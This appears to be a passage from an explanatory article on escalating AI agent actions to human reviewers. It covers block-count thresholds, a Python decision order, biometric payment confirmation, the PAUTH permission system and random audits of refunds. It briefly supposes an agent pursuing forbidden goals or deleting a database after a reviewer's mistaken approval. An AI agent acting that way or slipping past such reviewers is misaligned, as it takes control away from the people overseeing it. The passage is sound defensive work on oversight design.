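Counting blocked actions is a useful backup for deciding when to hand over to a person, but a poor main rule. Three blocks in a row may show that an agent is pursuing something it shouldn't. A total of 20 is less informative in a long session, because a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 blocks in 5,000 harmless actions. Neither count reflects how much damage an action could do, so one mistaken approval could let an agent delete a database without triggering a handover.

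The shop could decide in this order:

```python
if forbidden(action):              block()
elif high_stakes(action):          ask_employee()
elif permission_unclear(action):   ask_requester()
elif reviewer(action) == "allow":  run()
else:                              return_to_agent()
```

High-stakes actions should go to a person even if the automated reviewer would allow them. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, after reporting that its testers had done badly, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers were answering routine prompts in the middle of a task, whereas an engineer who expects one database change a week can check the target, the backups and the reason for the change. Her company has to keep such reviews rare enough for her to do this.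 It can still run the automated reviewer first, as long as she doesn't see its verdict before forming her own.

Purchases and large refunds belong in this group too. OpenAI's *Kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the Hungarian edition of its release notes, describes a ChatGPT wallet that shows the user the merchant, items and total, then requires a face or fingerprint scan before the agent pays. At the shop, an employee has to approve the $4,000 laptop refund, since the customer, who gets the money, would readily approve it.

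When permission is unclear, the question should go to whoever gave the instruction. Another employee can recognise a dangerous deletion but can only guess which job a colleague meant by "cancel my job". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, a system that turns a user's request into exact rules for the tool calls it permits. If the request leaves a detail such as the recipient open, PAUTH asks the user. In testing, it did so for 29 tasks and blocked all 634 unauthorised calls. This approach suits a bank transfer better than an open-ended coding job, for which nobody can list the necessary calls in advance.

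An automated reviewer that times out or returns an unusable answer has made no decision, so the software should hold the action and retry the review, then ask a person if it still fails. The reviewer's mistaken approvals are harder to find because none of these rules sends them to a person. They would turn up only in a check of completed actions, such as the 20 refunds below the threshold that the shop picks at random and investigates each day.
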